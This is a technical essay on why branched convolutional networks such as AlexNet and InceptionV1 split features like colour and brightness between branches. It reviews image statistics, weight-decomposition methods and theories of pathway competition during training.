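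He found features for complex geometric shapes in the 5×5 branch of mixed4a, as Voss and colleagues had suggested. In the next four layers, the 5×5 features he describes mostly respond to animals. Those in mixed4b respond to animals in particular positions, such as facing left or right, while some in mixed4d and mixed4e respond to body parts and particular species. He also found colour features in the 1×1 branch of mixed4d.

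These are selected examples, and Bozoukov did not categorise all the features in any branch. ImageNet has many animal categories, so animal features are likely to be common throughout these layers. To show that the 5×5 branches specialise in animals, he would also need to show that such features are rarer in the other branches.

His numerical evidence is the share of each feature that lies in a branch. In mixed4d, the 5×5 branch's share of the animal-part features is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This looks like a strong concentration because the branch has only 64 of the layer's 528 units (12%), but how strong it is depends on how he calculated the share.

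The length, or norm, of a direction is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For example, if a feature has a weight of 0.6 on one unit in the branch and 0.8 on one unit outside it, its norm is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The part in the branch has a norm of 0.6, so its share of the norm is 60%, but its share of the squared norm is 36%. Unlike shares of the norm, shares of the squared norm add up to 100% across branches.

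Suppose a feature's weights are random and of similar size in every branch. A branch with m of the layer's n units will then contain about m/n of the squared norm. Its share of the norm will be about √(m/n), which is much larger than m/n when the branch is small.

| Layer | Units in 5×5 branch | Units in layer | Share of squared norm for a random direction | Share of norm for a random direction |
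|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 96 | 480 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| mixed4a | 48 | 512 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| mixed4b | 64 | 512 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| mixed4c | 64 | 512 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| mixed4d | 64 | 528 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| mixed4e | 128 | 832 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

If Bozoukov's figures are shares of the squared norm, the animal-part features have three to five times as much of their weight in the 5×5 branch as a random direction would. If they are shares of the norm, the features' 0.4 to 0.6 compares with 0.35 for a random direction. The squared shares are then 0.16 to 0.36, about 1.3 to 3 times the random level. The branch would still hold more of each feature than expected at random, but less than half of it, which would contradict Bozoukov's conclusion that the 5×5 units represent most of the animal features.

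Bozoukov's wording suggests the second reading. He calls one feature in mixed4c specialised because about 40% of its "total norm" comes from the 5×5 branch, but he doesn't compare that share with what chance would produce. If weights were drawn independently from a normal distribution, about one direction in 20 would reach 40% in that layer, so roughly 400 of the autoencoder's 8,192 features would do so by chance.

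Gorton's results do better on the same test. If her figures are also shares of the norm, a random direction in mixed3b would score about 45%, and her features range from far below that to far above it. This baseline is approximate, since some branches may respond more strongly than others and real features don't have random weights. Comparing each feature with the others in its layer would give a better baseline.

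Bozoukov also argues that similar features appear in branches with the same kernel size from layer to layer. He cites a circuit that runs from features for left- and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through an animal feature in mixed4c, to features for dogs' fur and legs in mixed4d. By his measure, all of these features are located mainly in 5×5 branches. But every branch in mixed4c takes input from all four branches of mixed4b, so the architecture doesn't favour connections between 5×5 branches. A single circuit doesn't show that 5×5 branches are connected more strongly to each other than to branches of other sizes.

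The colour features are a counterexample. In mixed3a, the units that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, while in mixed4d Bozoukov finds colour features in the 1×1 branch, which has no bottleneck to separate it from the rest of the layer. If colour features do gather there, it is probably because recognising a colour doesn't require a wide view, which supports the kernel-size explanation.

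Bozoukov's study appears to be the only later one devoted to InceptionV1's branches. Other researchers have continued to use sparse autoencoders on image classifiers. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Sharma (2026) applied one to the final feature stage of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, to see whether it would produce interpretable features.

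Goodfire, an interpretability company, points out that sparse autoencoders represent each concept as a single straight line, although some concepts inside networks have curved, multidimensional structures. Curve orientation could be one of these, because it varies continuously around a full circle. An autoencoder would divide it into separate features, each with its own share in the 5×5 branch. Goodfire's alternative looks for groups of directions, so a researcher could use it to measure how much of a whole family of curve features lies in one branch.

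## Explaining the split by the image data

AlexNet's colour filters could end up in the same branch because colour and brightness are already separate in photographs. Voss and colleagues point out that branched and unbranched networks learn many of the same first-layer features, including edge and colour filters, so the weights between those features and the next layer are probably similar too. They suggest that the first two layers of an ordinary network already contain two sub-networks with fairly small weights between them, and that each sub-network forms in one branch when the network is branched.

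This explanation is right only if training on photographs produces separate filters for colour and brightness, and the next layer combines colour filters mainly with other colour filters. Research on natural images helps explain the separate filters, but finding out how the next layer combines them requires examining the weights of trained networks.

### Brightness and colour in natural scenes

Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, recorded 12 scenes of leaves, bark, rocks and streams at 43 wavelengths. For nearly 200,000 pixels, they calculated how strongly the light would excite the three kinds of cone in the human eye, which are most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. They took logarithms of these responses, subtracted each image's average and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular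 directions along which the data are uncorrelated and ranks them by how much the data vary along each.

| Direction | Approximate formula | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | (L + M + S)/√3 | 0.353 |
| Blue–yellow | (L + M − 2S)/√6 | 0.0732 |
| Red–green | (L − M)/√2 | 0.00745 |

Brightness varied about five times as much as blue–yellow and 47 times as much as red–green.

PCA always returns uncorrelated directions, so the lack of correlation at a single pixel is not a discovery about nature. Two channels are enough to see why a brightness direction and a colour direction come out. If R and G have the same variance V and a correlation of ρ, then

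covariance of (R + G) and (R − G) = V − V = 0

variance of (R + G) = 2V(1 + ρ)

variance of (R − G) = 2V(1 − ρ)

The sum of the two channels is a brightness signal and their difference is a colour signal. These signals are uncorrelated when the channels have equal variance, and brightness varies more than colour when the correlation ρ between the channels is positive. At ρ = 0.99, the variance of brightness is 199 times that of colour, so its standard deviation is about 14 times as large.

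Ruderman and colleagues got a more informative result when they repeated the analysis on patches of 3 × 3 pixels, each described by 27 numbers. Nearly all of the 27 directions consisted of brightness alone, blue–yellow alone or red–green alone, rather than a mixture of brightness and colour such as a bright centre with a reddish surround. A linear prediction of a pixel's colour therefore gains almost nothing from the brightness of the pixels around it.

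Some of this pattern comes from the eye. L and M cones absorb many of the same wavelengths, so their signals would be correlated even if the light were random. When Ruderman and colleagues repeated the calculation for light whose wavelengths fluctuated independently, they got three similar directions, but blue–yellow varied nearly as much as brightness.

Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski (2002), in *Color opponency is an efficient representation of spectral properties in natural scenes*, separated the effect of natural light from that of overlapping cone sensitivities by replacing the cones with hypothetical receptors that had no wavelengths in common. In natural scenes, the correlation between L and M signals was 0.99 for human cones and 0.94 for the hypothetical receptors. With random light, it was 0.91 for human cones and zero for the hypothetical receptors. Natural light alone is therefore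 enough to produce strong correlations between colour channels. This matters for neural networks because the red, green and blue channels of a photograph differ from human cone responses.

Lee and colleagues also applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 7 × 7 pixel patches from eight outdoor scenes. ICA looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible, which is a stricter condition than being uncorrelated, and it doesn't require the components to be perpendicular. It produced three main types of component: patches of uniform colour, colourless edges at various orientations, and edges between opposing colours, such as blue and yellow. The hypothetical receptors gave similar results. Hoyer and Hyvärinen's earlier paper, *Feature extraction from colour and stereo images using ICA* (2000), also found that the features divided into red/green, blue/yellow and bright/dark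 channels.

ICA uses no object categories or branches, so the statistics of natural images are enough to produce separate colour and brightness filters. The colour edges don't fit the simplest version of AlexNet's split, though, since they have both a colour and an orientation. Tamura found a few such filters in his branched networks, including a horizontal yellow-and-blue one.

### Uncorrelated signals can still depend on each other

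Two signals are uncorrelated if neither helps in a linear prediction of the other, and independent only if they carry no information about each other. Brightness and colour meet only the first condition, because both tend to change at the borders of objects. Ruderman and colleagues explain that a border is likely to bring a large change in all three signals, but the direction of one change doesn't predict the direction of another. For example, a dark branch might be redder or greener than the leaves behind it.

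In an example with eight pairs of neighbouring pixels, four pairs lie inside objects, where neither brightness nor colour changes. The other four lie across borders, where the changes in brightness and colour are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Both signals change by zero on average, and the products of the changes add up to 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0, so the correlation is zero. But the squared changes are (4, 1) at every border and (0, 0) everywhere else, so their correlation is 1. A change in colour therefore implies a change in brightness, but not whether brightness went up or down.

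Lee and colleagues measured the remaining dependence with mutual information, which is zero only for independent signals. It averaged 0.1522 between pairs of signals in the original patches, 0.0123 after PCA and 0.0096 after ICA. PCA therefore removed about 92% of the dependence, and ICA removed slightly more.

Tamura found a related result in his branched networks. For each branch, he calculated how different the first-layer responses were for each pair of photographs in a set of 1,000. Pairs that produced similar responses in one branch tended to do so in the other, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.95 across the 16 networks. In one network with a clear colour split, the correlation was 0.80. So a colour branch and an edge branch can have very different filters and still provide much of the same information about an image. By the fifth layer, the typical correlation had fallen to 0.33.

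Combining colour with shape may also help a network recognise objects. Engilberge and colleagues found a unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 that responds mainly to yellow buses. The image statistics explain why a network might learn separate colour and brightness filters, but not why the second layer would keep the two apart.

### Is colour coarser than brightness?

AlexNet's colour filters are also coarser than its edge filters. In small patches of natural scenes, Ruderman and colleagues found that variation decreased as the patterns became finer, and that it decreased faster for brightness than for either colour signal. Relative to its total variation, colour therefore had more fine detail than brightness. These measurements don't support explaining the coarser filters by colour changing more gradually than brightness in natural scenes. The researchers suspected that the camera's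 optics had blurred the brightness signal, and that this blur cancelled out in the colour signals when they subtracted the logarithm of one cone's response from another's.

A better explanation is that fine colour detail is harder to use. The red–green signal varied by only about 1.7%, so Ruderman and colleagues concluded that judgements based on it would be reliable only with very little noise or considerable averaging over space and time. If each pixel's red–green value has a random error of 5%, the error at a single pixel is about three times the typical signal. Averaging over a 3 × 3 patch reduces the error to 5%/√9, or about 1.7%, and averaging over a 9 × 9 patch reduces it to about 0.6%, but this helps only if the colour stays roughly constant across the patch. Brightness varies so much more that a filter can detect it without averaging, so a fine brightness filter is useful where an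 equally fine red–green filter would respond mostly to noise.

This argument agrees with the coarse colour filters in all 16 of Tamura's AlexNet-based networks, but it was made about eyes, and nobody in these studies measured how noisy the colour signal is in ImageNet's photographs. The 12 scenes are also a narrow sample. Ruderman and colleagues avoided blue sky and warn that the choice of scenes affects colour statistics much more than spatial ones.

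### Looking for the division in an unbranched network

To find out whether the second layer keeps colour and brightness apart, Voss and colleagues examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which has no branches at that point. They took the absolute value of each weight, because a strong negative weight is as much a connection as a strong positive one. The result can be written as a table, |W|, with a row for each first-layer unit and a column for each second-layer unit. (Where a whole kernel connects two units, a researcher has to reduce it to one number, for instance by adding up its absolute values.)

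They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites the table as a sum of simpler tables:

|W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular vectors u and v are lists of numbers, with one number per first-layer unit in each u and one per second-layer unit in each v. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on run from largest to smallest and indicate how much of the table each term accounts for. First-layer units with similar numbers in the leading vectors tend to connect to the same second-layer units, so plotting those numbers places units with similar connections close together.

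In the network trained on ImageNet, the leading vector had colour filters towards one end and black-and-white filters towards the other. The next vector seemed to order the filters by frequency. In a copy of InceptionV1 trained on the scene photographs of Places365, the leading vector also separated colour from black and white. Voss and colleagues labelled the axes of their plots "color?" and "frequency?".

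This looks like the latent division they were hoping to find, but the leading vector can be misleading. Suppose two colour filters and two edge filters connect to four second-layer units with these absolute weights:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour filter A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour filter B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge filter A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Edge filter B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

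The table has two groups, and the weights within each group are three times as large as the weights between groups. Multiplying the table by the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 in every row, or 8 × (1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (4, 4, −4, −4), or 4 × (1, 1, −1, −1). Because the table is symmetric, these two vectors are singular vectors, with singular values of 8 and 4. The other two singular values are zero.

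The leading vector gives all four filters the same number, so it contains no information about the groups. Only the next vector separates colour from edges. This happens because the table has no negative entries. The leading vectors are the unit vectors u and v that maximise uᵀ|W|v, and removing every minus sign from both can't make that value smaller. So there is always a leading vector with no negative numbers, and it mostly reflects how strongly each unit connects overall.

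It can even suggest groups that don't exist. Suppose instead that both colour filters connect to every second-layer unit with a weight of 3, and both edge filters connect to every unit with a weight of 1:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour filter A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Colour filter B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Edge filter A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge filter B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

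Every second-layer unit now combines colour and edges in the same proportions, so there is no split for a pair of branches to reveal. But the leading vector is proportional to (3, 3, 1, 1), so a plot would still show the colour filters at one end and the edge filters at the other.

The usual remedy is to centre the table before the decomposition. In the example with two real groups, subtracting the overall average of 2 leaves 1 within groups and −1 between them, and the leading vector becomes (1, 1, −1, −1). In the example without groups, however, the same subtraction leaves two rows of 1s and two rows of −1s, so the false division survives. To remove it, a researcher has to allow for each unit's own total. The weight expected from totals alone is

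row total × column total / total of the whole table

In the second table, the expected weight is 12 × 8/32 = 3 for a colour filter and 4 × 8/32 = 1 for an edge filter. Subtracting these weights leaves zeros everywhere, as it should. In the first table, every expected weight is 2, so the real groups remain after subtraction.

*Branch Specialization* describes a decomposition of the absolute weights and doesn't mention centring. The credits list the same work as "weight PCA experiments", and PCA normally involves subtracting an average. But subtracting each column's average wouldn't remove the false division in the second table, because every column there has an average of 2.

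If Voss and colleagues didn't centre the weights, their colour axis might show only that colour and edge filters differ in the size of their outgoing weights. The frequency axis would then be the better guide to which filters connect to different units. Plotting each filter's position against its total outgoing weight would show whether this had happened.

A unit's total is also partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLUs, doubling a first-layer filter and its bias doubles all its responses. If its outgoing weights were then halved, the network would compute the same thing, but that filter's row in |W| would be half as large. Rescaling the filters so that their responses are equally strong on average would make the totals easier to compare.

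Voss and colleagues also don't report the singular values, so readers can't tell how much of the wiring the colour axis accounts for. They don't compare the axis with one from shuffled weights either, though even a table of random numbers has leading singular vectors. The latent division requires relatively small weights between the two groups, but filters could be ordered from most to least colourful even if those weights were large. In the first table, 8 of the 32 units of weight (a quarter) run between colour and edges. Measuring this fraction in InceptionV1, split at the best dividing point, and comparing it with the fraction for shuffled weights would test the hypothesis more directly.

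The frequency axis led the researchers to a prediction, which their four-branch network seemed to bear out. This success doesn't depend on how they handled the averages.

### What happens when the images change

To separate the influence of the images from that of the architecture, someone would have to train branched networks on images with different colour statistics.

One test would be to train two-branch networks on greyscale copies of ImageNet. These networks couldn't split by colour, but they might split by frequency or orientation instead. If they did so in most runs, that would suggest that branches divide along whatever difference is available, and that colour is the largest one in ordinary photographs. Another test would be to keep the colours but strengthen the red–green signal until it varies as much as brightness. If colour filters are coarse because the signal is weak, they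 should become finer.

A more drastic test would use artificial images whose red, green and blue channels vary independently and with equal variance. With ρ = 0, the sum and the difference of two channels have the same variance, so brightness is no longer the dominant signal. If the data explanation is right, the usual split between colourless and colour filters would disappear. If the split still appeared, the cause would have to be the network or its training.

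Researchers have run similar experiments on networks without branches. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) examined two kinds of unit. Spectrally opponent units are excited by some colours and inhibited by others, and spatially opponent units respond in opposite ways to different patterns or positions. Randomly shuffling the colour channels of the training images removed all spectral opponency, but spatial opponency remained. Converting the images to CIELAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour, barely changed the number of units that were opponent in both ways.

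The paper concludes that opponent units arise from the statistics of natural images. The shuffling result shows that colour units depend on the training data, but also that a lack of correlation is not enough to produce them. Shuffling preserves the differences between channels but makes it unpredictable which channel contains which colour. If every order of the channels is equally likely, all three have the same variance and the same correlation with one another, so PCA would still find a brightness direction and two colour directions uncorrelated with it. The networks nevertheless stopped learning colour-opponent units, presumably because a difference between two channels no longer helped to identify an object. The data explanation therefore has to include how colours relate to the object categories, as well as how they vary from pixel to pixel.

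Architecture also affects where such units form. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, trained 2,490 networks in nine settings, many of them with a bottleneck near the start. In the networks with a bottleneck, almost all the bottleneck units became both spatially and colour opponent, while the units in the next layer became non-opponent. Networks without a bottleneck were not organised this way. The same kind of images can therefore produce sorted or mixed units, depending on the architecture. However, this sorting is between successive layers, not parallel branches.

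The order in which a network receives its images can matter too. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, trained copies of a modified AlexNet on ImageNet. Some copies received sharp colour images for all 200 passes through the data. Others received blurred greyscale images for the first 100 passes and sharp colour images for the rest, to imitate an infant's developing vision.

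The second group learned many coarse, colourless filters and kept them through 100 training passes over sharp colour images. The copies trained normally had no clear relationship between colour and frequency, apart from a few fine, colourless filters. The pattern held across five random starts and several other versions of the network and training schedule. The architecture and the final set of photographs therefore don't fully determine the link between coarse filters and colour. Vogelsang and colleagues compared whole first layers, so their experiment doesn't show how such filters would divide between branches.

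If the split between branches reflects a division already present in photographs, it should appear in nearly every run. Tamura's results for deeper layers are nearly that consistent. He used feature visualisation to produce an image for each unit and measured how colourful it was. The branches differed significantly in 15 of the 16 AlexNet-based networks at the second and third layers, and in all 16 at the fourth and fifth. One network had no significant colour split among its first-layer filters, but one of its branches was clearly more colourful from the second layer onwards. Deeper layers have more units, so smaller differences can reach significance there. Even so, judging by the first-layer filters alone seems to underestimate how reliably separate branches divide by colour.

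The images can't explain why the strength of the division still varied so much between networks, because every network learned from the same ones.

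## Explaining the split by competition during training

AlexNet's two branches have the same design and receive the same images. At the start of training they differ only in their random weights, so the colour split must develop from those small differences. Voss and colleagues suggested informally how this could happen, and later researchers analysed the competition between branches mathematically in simplified networks. Their analysis explains why one branch might take over a feature, but it explains less well why the colour features end up in the same branch.

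### A feedback loop inside each branch

In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues propose a positive feedback loop. The first layer of a branch benefits from learning features its second layer can use, and the second layer benefits from using features the first layer provides. If one branch happens to start with slightly more colour filters, its second layer learns to use colour, which makes further colour filters more useful there than in the other branch. Voss and colleagues describe this as their intuition and report no measurements of a network during training.

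They also suggest that if parts of a network can't communicate much, similar features should be close together because they probably need to share more information. For example, suppose a two-branch network needs four second-layer features, two that combine colour filters C1 and C2 in different ways and two that combine edge filters E1 and E2. If one branch computes both colour features and the other computes both edge features, each branch needs two first-layer filters, four in total. If each branch computes one of each, both branches need all four filters, eight in total. AlexNet has only 48 first-layer filters per branch, so grouping similar features would leave room for more features.

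This saving depends on second-layer features combining colour mainly with colour and edges mainly with edges, so the feedback loop still requires something in the images or the task to make those combinations useful.

The loop makes several predictions that researchers could test:

- The split should start small and grow during training. Adding a few colour filters to one branch at the start should usually make it the colour branch.
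- Colour filters should not gather in one branch if the second layer takes input from both.
- Keeping the second layer's weights fixed at random values should weaken the split, because that layer could no longer adapt to the first.

Voss and colleagues' four-branch network doesn't clearly test the second prediction, because they describe only its first layer as split. The second layer was presumably split too, but if it instead took input from all four branches, the loop couldn't explain why similar filters gathered.

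Bozoukov asks whether the loop also links the 5×5 branches of neighbouring InceptionV1 blocks. The loop gives no reason to expect this, because the branches join between blocks.

### The error signal that branches share

The feedback loop concerns the layers within a branch, but branches also affect one another through the network's errors. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, studied networks whose output is the sum of M branches:

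f(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_M(x)

Training changes each weight according to the gradient of the loss L, which measures the network's error. For a weight w in branch k, the gradient is

∂L/∂w = (∂v_k/∂w) × (∂L/∂f)

The first factor depends only on branch k, and the second is the same for every branch. With a squared-error loss, L = ½(f − y)², the shared factor is f − y, the difference between the network's output and the correct answer y. (If the network has several outputs, both factors are lists of numbers, and the product becomes a sum over outputs.)

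Suppose the correct answer is 1, branch A outputs 0.9 and branch B outputs 0. The shared factor is −0.1, so branch B receives only a small correction, although its own output is wrong by 1. If branch A also output 0, the factor would be −1. Once one branch handles an example well, the others have little left to learn from it.

The same reasoning applies to AlexNet, except that its branches meet inside the third-layer units instead of at the final output. The shared factor is therefore the error signal that reaches those units from later layers. Each branch receives this signal through its own connections to the third layer.

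Brokman and Gilboa first tested the idea on two toy problems in which each branch was a single unit. The units used a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. In one problem, the network had to output 1 when the input was −1 or 1, and 0.5 when it was 0. They trained 1,000 networks for each number of branches from 2 to 30, and nearly all those with ten or more branches succeeded. In a typical two-branch network, only one branch was active in each region of the input.

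The other problem had four points to fit. Brokman and Gilboa called a branch active if its response was at least 10% as strong as the strongest branch's, and silent otherwise. The number of active branches barely changed as they added more branches. In one network with 20 branches, only three were active.

These results show units dividing up a task, but they don't show an effect of branching, because a branch with one unit is the same as a unit in an ordinary hidden layer with its outgoing weight fixed at 1.

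Their larger experiment used real branches. They summed the class scores of 16 small residual networks and trained them jointly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each branch had about 80,000 weights, so the whole network had about 1.3 million, compared with 11.2 million in the standard network they had slimmed down. After training, some branches contributed strongly to particular classes, while others contributed almost nothing.

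Some branches also specialised within a class. For horses, deer and birds, Brokman and Gilboa selected the 2% of test images on which each of two branches was most confident. One branch's images were mainly close-ups of heads and the other's were mainly whole bodies, though this is a description of the selected images, not a count.

The experiment shows that branches can become different without being assigned different tasks, but the result doesn't look much like AlexNet's colour split. The experiment's branches were complete classifiers that specialised in different kinds of image, and several did almost nothing. AlexNet's branches compute early features for every image, and both contribute many filters.

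### What the gradient argument proves

The gradient formula is exact whenever branches have separate weights and the network adds their outputs. It shows that branches influence one another's training only through the shared factor, but not that they must specialise. Two branches that started with identical weights would receive identical gradients at every step and stay identical, so a proof of specialisation has to show that small differences between branches grow during training.

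Brokman and Gilboa instead consider the end of training, when the gradient is close to zero. They assume that it is close to zero for each training example separately, and that the network fits only a few examples perfectly, so the shared factor is rarely zero. Given a further assumption about how a branch's gradients relate to one another, the branch-specific factor must be zero for most combinations of weight and example. A small change in one branch would then leave the gradients in the others almost unchanged, so each branch could settle into its own solution.

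They checked this using the Hessian, a table showing how changing each weight affects the gradient for every other weight. If the branches are independent, the large entries should form one block per branch. By the end of training, the table for the first-layer weights of the 16-branch network consisted almost entirely of such blocks.

The assumptions are open to question. Training can stop improving when the gradients from different examples cancel out, even if none of them is zero. Perfect fits are not always rare either, since a toy network counted as successful only when it fitted every point almost exactly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Brokman and Gilboa limited the scores to between −1 and 1 and used those two values as the targets, which made exact fits possible there too. They conjecture that the branch-specific factor is the main source of stability. Even if this is correct, we couldn't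 use it to predict which features each branch will learn.

### How depth amplifies a small lead

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) shows how small differences grow in a simplified network. The network has no nonlinearities, so each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix. A pathway with D weight matrices therefore multiplies its input by their product, and the network adds up the pathways' results. The last matrix connects the pathway to the shared output, so the pathway has D − 1 hidden layers.

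A network like this can learn only a linear relationship between inputs and outputs. Learning is still complicated, because the effect of changing one matrix depends on all the others in its pathway.

The correlations between inputs and outputs contain the relationship the network has to learn. Singular value decomposition separates these correlations into modes, each pairing a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output. In a set of photographs, for example, a mode might pair reddish regions with categories of object that are often red. The singular value S measures the strength of the mode.

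Shi and colleagues showed that, when the layers are very wide and the weights start at random, each mode develops independently of the others. They assume uncorrelated inputs and very small training steps. After a change of coordinates, two numbers describe one mode in one pathway: q, which is the same for all the hidden layers and starts at 1, and p, which describes the last matrix and starts close to 0. The pathway's contribution to the mode is

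K = p × q^(D−1)

Let E be the part of the mode that the network has not yet learned, which is S minus the contributions of all the pathways. Leaving out a constant that sets the overall speed, the two numbers change as follows:

dp/dt = q^(D−1) × E

dq/dt = p × q^(D−2) × E

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dq/dp = p/q, or q dq = p dp. So q² − p² stays at its starting value, which is 1 when p starts at 0 and very close to 1 when p starts slightly above it. Therefore

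q = √(1 + p²)

dp/dt = (1 + p²)^((D−1)/2) × E

This is an exact version of the feedback loop for one feature. As p grows, q grows too, and a larger q makes p grow faster. Extra layers raise the power and strengthen the effect.

The error E is the same for every pathway, so it cancels when we compare pathways A and B:

dp_A/dp_B = [(1 + p_A²)/(1 + p_B²)]^((D−1)/2)

If A is ahead, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so A's lead increases.

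Suppose that S = 10, p_A starts at 0.1 and p_B starts at 0. With D = 3, the power is 1, and the equation becomes

dp_A/(1 + p_A²) = dp_B/(1 + p_B²)

Integrating both sides shows that arctan p_A − arctan p_B stays at arctan 0.1. The formula for the tangent of a difference then gives

p_B = (p_A − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1p_A)

Learning stops when the contributions add up to 10. With D = 3, each contribution is p(1 + p²), so the solution is p_A ≈ 1.662 and p_B ≈ 1.340. Pathway A contributes about 6.3 and pathway B about 3.7. The same method gives these results for other depths:

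| Weight matrices per pathway (D) | Hidden layers per pathway | Pathway A's share | Pathway B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 2 | 63% | 37% |
| 6 | 5 | 82% | 18% |
| 8 | 7 | 88% | 12% |

The first row is a useful baseline, but it doesn't describe real branches because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the division into pathways is arbitrary in a network with one hidden layer.

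The split depends on the size of the initial lead as well as the depth. If p_A starts at 0.5 instead of 0.1, pathway A's share at D = 3 rises from 63% to 89%. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the pathways start equal and share every mode equally. Real layers have finite width, so chance gives one pathway a lead. Shi and colleagues expect larger leads in practical networks than their theory assumes, because programmers don't always scale the starting weights to the width of the layer.

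A test of the theory used a small task with eight objects and 15 properties arranged like a family tree. All the objects shared one property, each half shared another, and so on down to one unique property per object. The networks had two pathways with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. At D = 2, the pathways shared the modes fairly evenly. The split was already uneven at D = 3 and D = 4, and by D = 7 the strongest modes were concentrated in one pathway or the other.

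Networks with ReLU or tanh nonlinearities followed the same general trend, though Shi and colleagues had to train them for longer. The simulations suggest that the effect also occurs in nonlinear networks, but they don't show how reliably, because Shi and colleagues present individual training runs without statistics over many random starts.

### Why the colour features end up together

In this theory, the pathways compete separately for each mode. Shi and colleagues note that different modes won't necessarily concentrate in different pathways. When they trained the D = 7 network from two random starts, the strongest modes were concentrated both times, but not always in the same pathway.

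AlexNet's colour split requires coordination between modes. Suppose the only modes were brightness, blue–yellow and red–green, and each ended up in one of two branches at random. Two of the eight equally likely arrangements would put both colour modes in one branch and brightness in the other, so a quarter of networks would have a colour split. With more colour and brightness modes, a clean split would be rarer. Yet nearly all of Flachot and Gegenfurtner's AlexNets had a significant split.

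AlexNet also doesn't have one branch that takes most of the colour and most of the brightness. That would happen if the random starting weights gave one branch an advantage in every mode, which is possible.

Another difficulty is that AlexNet's branches have only two separate layers before the third layer combines them, which corresponds to D = 3. At that depth, a small lead in the worked example becomes a share of only 63%. A larger initial lead could produce a more extreme result, but it would not bring the colour modes together.

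Tamura's AlexNet-based networks had five separate convolutional layers, which corresponds to D = 6, so the theory predicts more concentration in them. Their first-layer split was less regular than AlexNet's, but the more consistent split in their deeper layers fits the prediction better. The theory describes the contribution of a whole pathway, so the deeper layers may be the fairer comparison. A proper test would change only the number of separate layers.

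Colour features can attract one another only if learning one makes the next easier to learn in the same branch. This can't happen in Shi and colleagues' theory, because they assume very wide layers in which modes never compete for units. Sharing filters, as in the four-feature example, would give no advantage in such layers. Limited width could therefore be part of the missing explanation. The nonlinearity is another possibility, because a ReLU makes what a unit learns from one feature depend on the others it receives.

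### Gated networks

A ReLU works like a switch that is on for positive inputs and off for negative ones. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied gated deep linear networks, in which the switches are separate from the weights and the researchers specify which units and connections are on for each training example. A pathway then learns like a linear network, but only from the examples for which it is on.

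Gated deep linear networks can solve problems that linear networks can't, such as XOR, in which the correct answer depends on whether two inputs are the same or different. Saxe and colleagues used a network with four pathways, each switched on for one of the four possible examples. Its error fell in almost the same way as that of an ordinary ReLU network with 128 hidden units.

One explanation describes learning as a race between pathways. In one example, a network has ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output, which makes 100 tasks. It could use a separate hidden pathway for each task or send all the tasks through the same one. If P tasks share a pathway, the equation for its hidden layer's learning speed contains the factor P/100. The factor is 0.01 for a pathway with one task and 1 for a pathway with all 100. Shared pathways therefore learn faster and come to dominate.

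This could help explain the colour split. A colour filter receives a training signal from every second-layer unit that uses it, so it should learn faster in a branch that already uses colour heavily. Related features would then tend to form in the same branch.

But Saxe and colleagues supply the gates along with the data, so their theory doesn't explain how a branch would learn to respond to colour. The race also favours sharing in general, which would tend to produce one representation for everything. For two branches to specialise, something else has to stop a single branch from learning both colour and edges, and a shortage of filters might do that.

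Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, worked backwards from ReLU networks to find the gates that reproduce their behaviour. Either of two gating patterns could solve a variation on XOR, and the ReLU network behaved like the one that learned faster. They then trained a network to list the properties of objects in three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context, and others mattered in only one.

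The network behaved as if it had four overlapping modules, rather than a separate module for each context. Three of them were context-specific, but each was active in two contexts and affected the outputs for all three, so the modules had to correct one another's errors. Adding contexts or hidden layers made the network reuse units more. The result suggests that nonlinearity and fast learning can favour mixing features over separating them, but it doesn't rule out specialisation in AlexNet, because this network had no built-in branches.

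*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, was more pessimistic about modules. It used data in which some features could be recombined to describe new objects, while others only identified individual objects. An undivided linear network always mixed the two. Giving each kind of output its own module helped, but the separation was complete only when each module also had its own inputs. A convolutional network with separate layers for two kinds of label also generalised better than an undivided one.

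AlexNet's branches have neither separate inputs nor separate labels, so by this theory they should not specialise completely. But complete specialisation is a strict standard, because a module fails if any irrelevant feature affects its output. A colour branch with a few edge filters would fail, even though it would be a clear case of branch specialisation. The theory is therefore consistent with the colour split but doesn't predict it.

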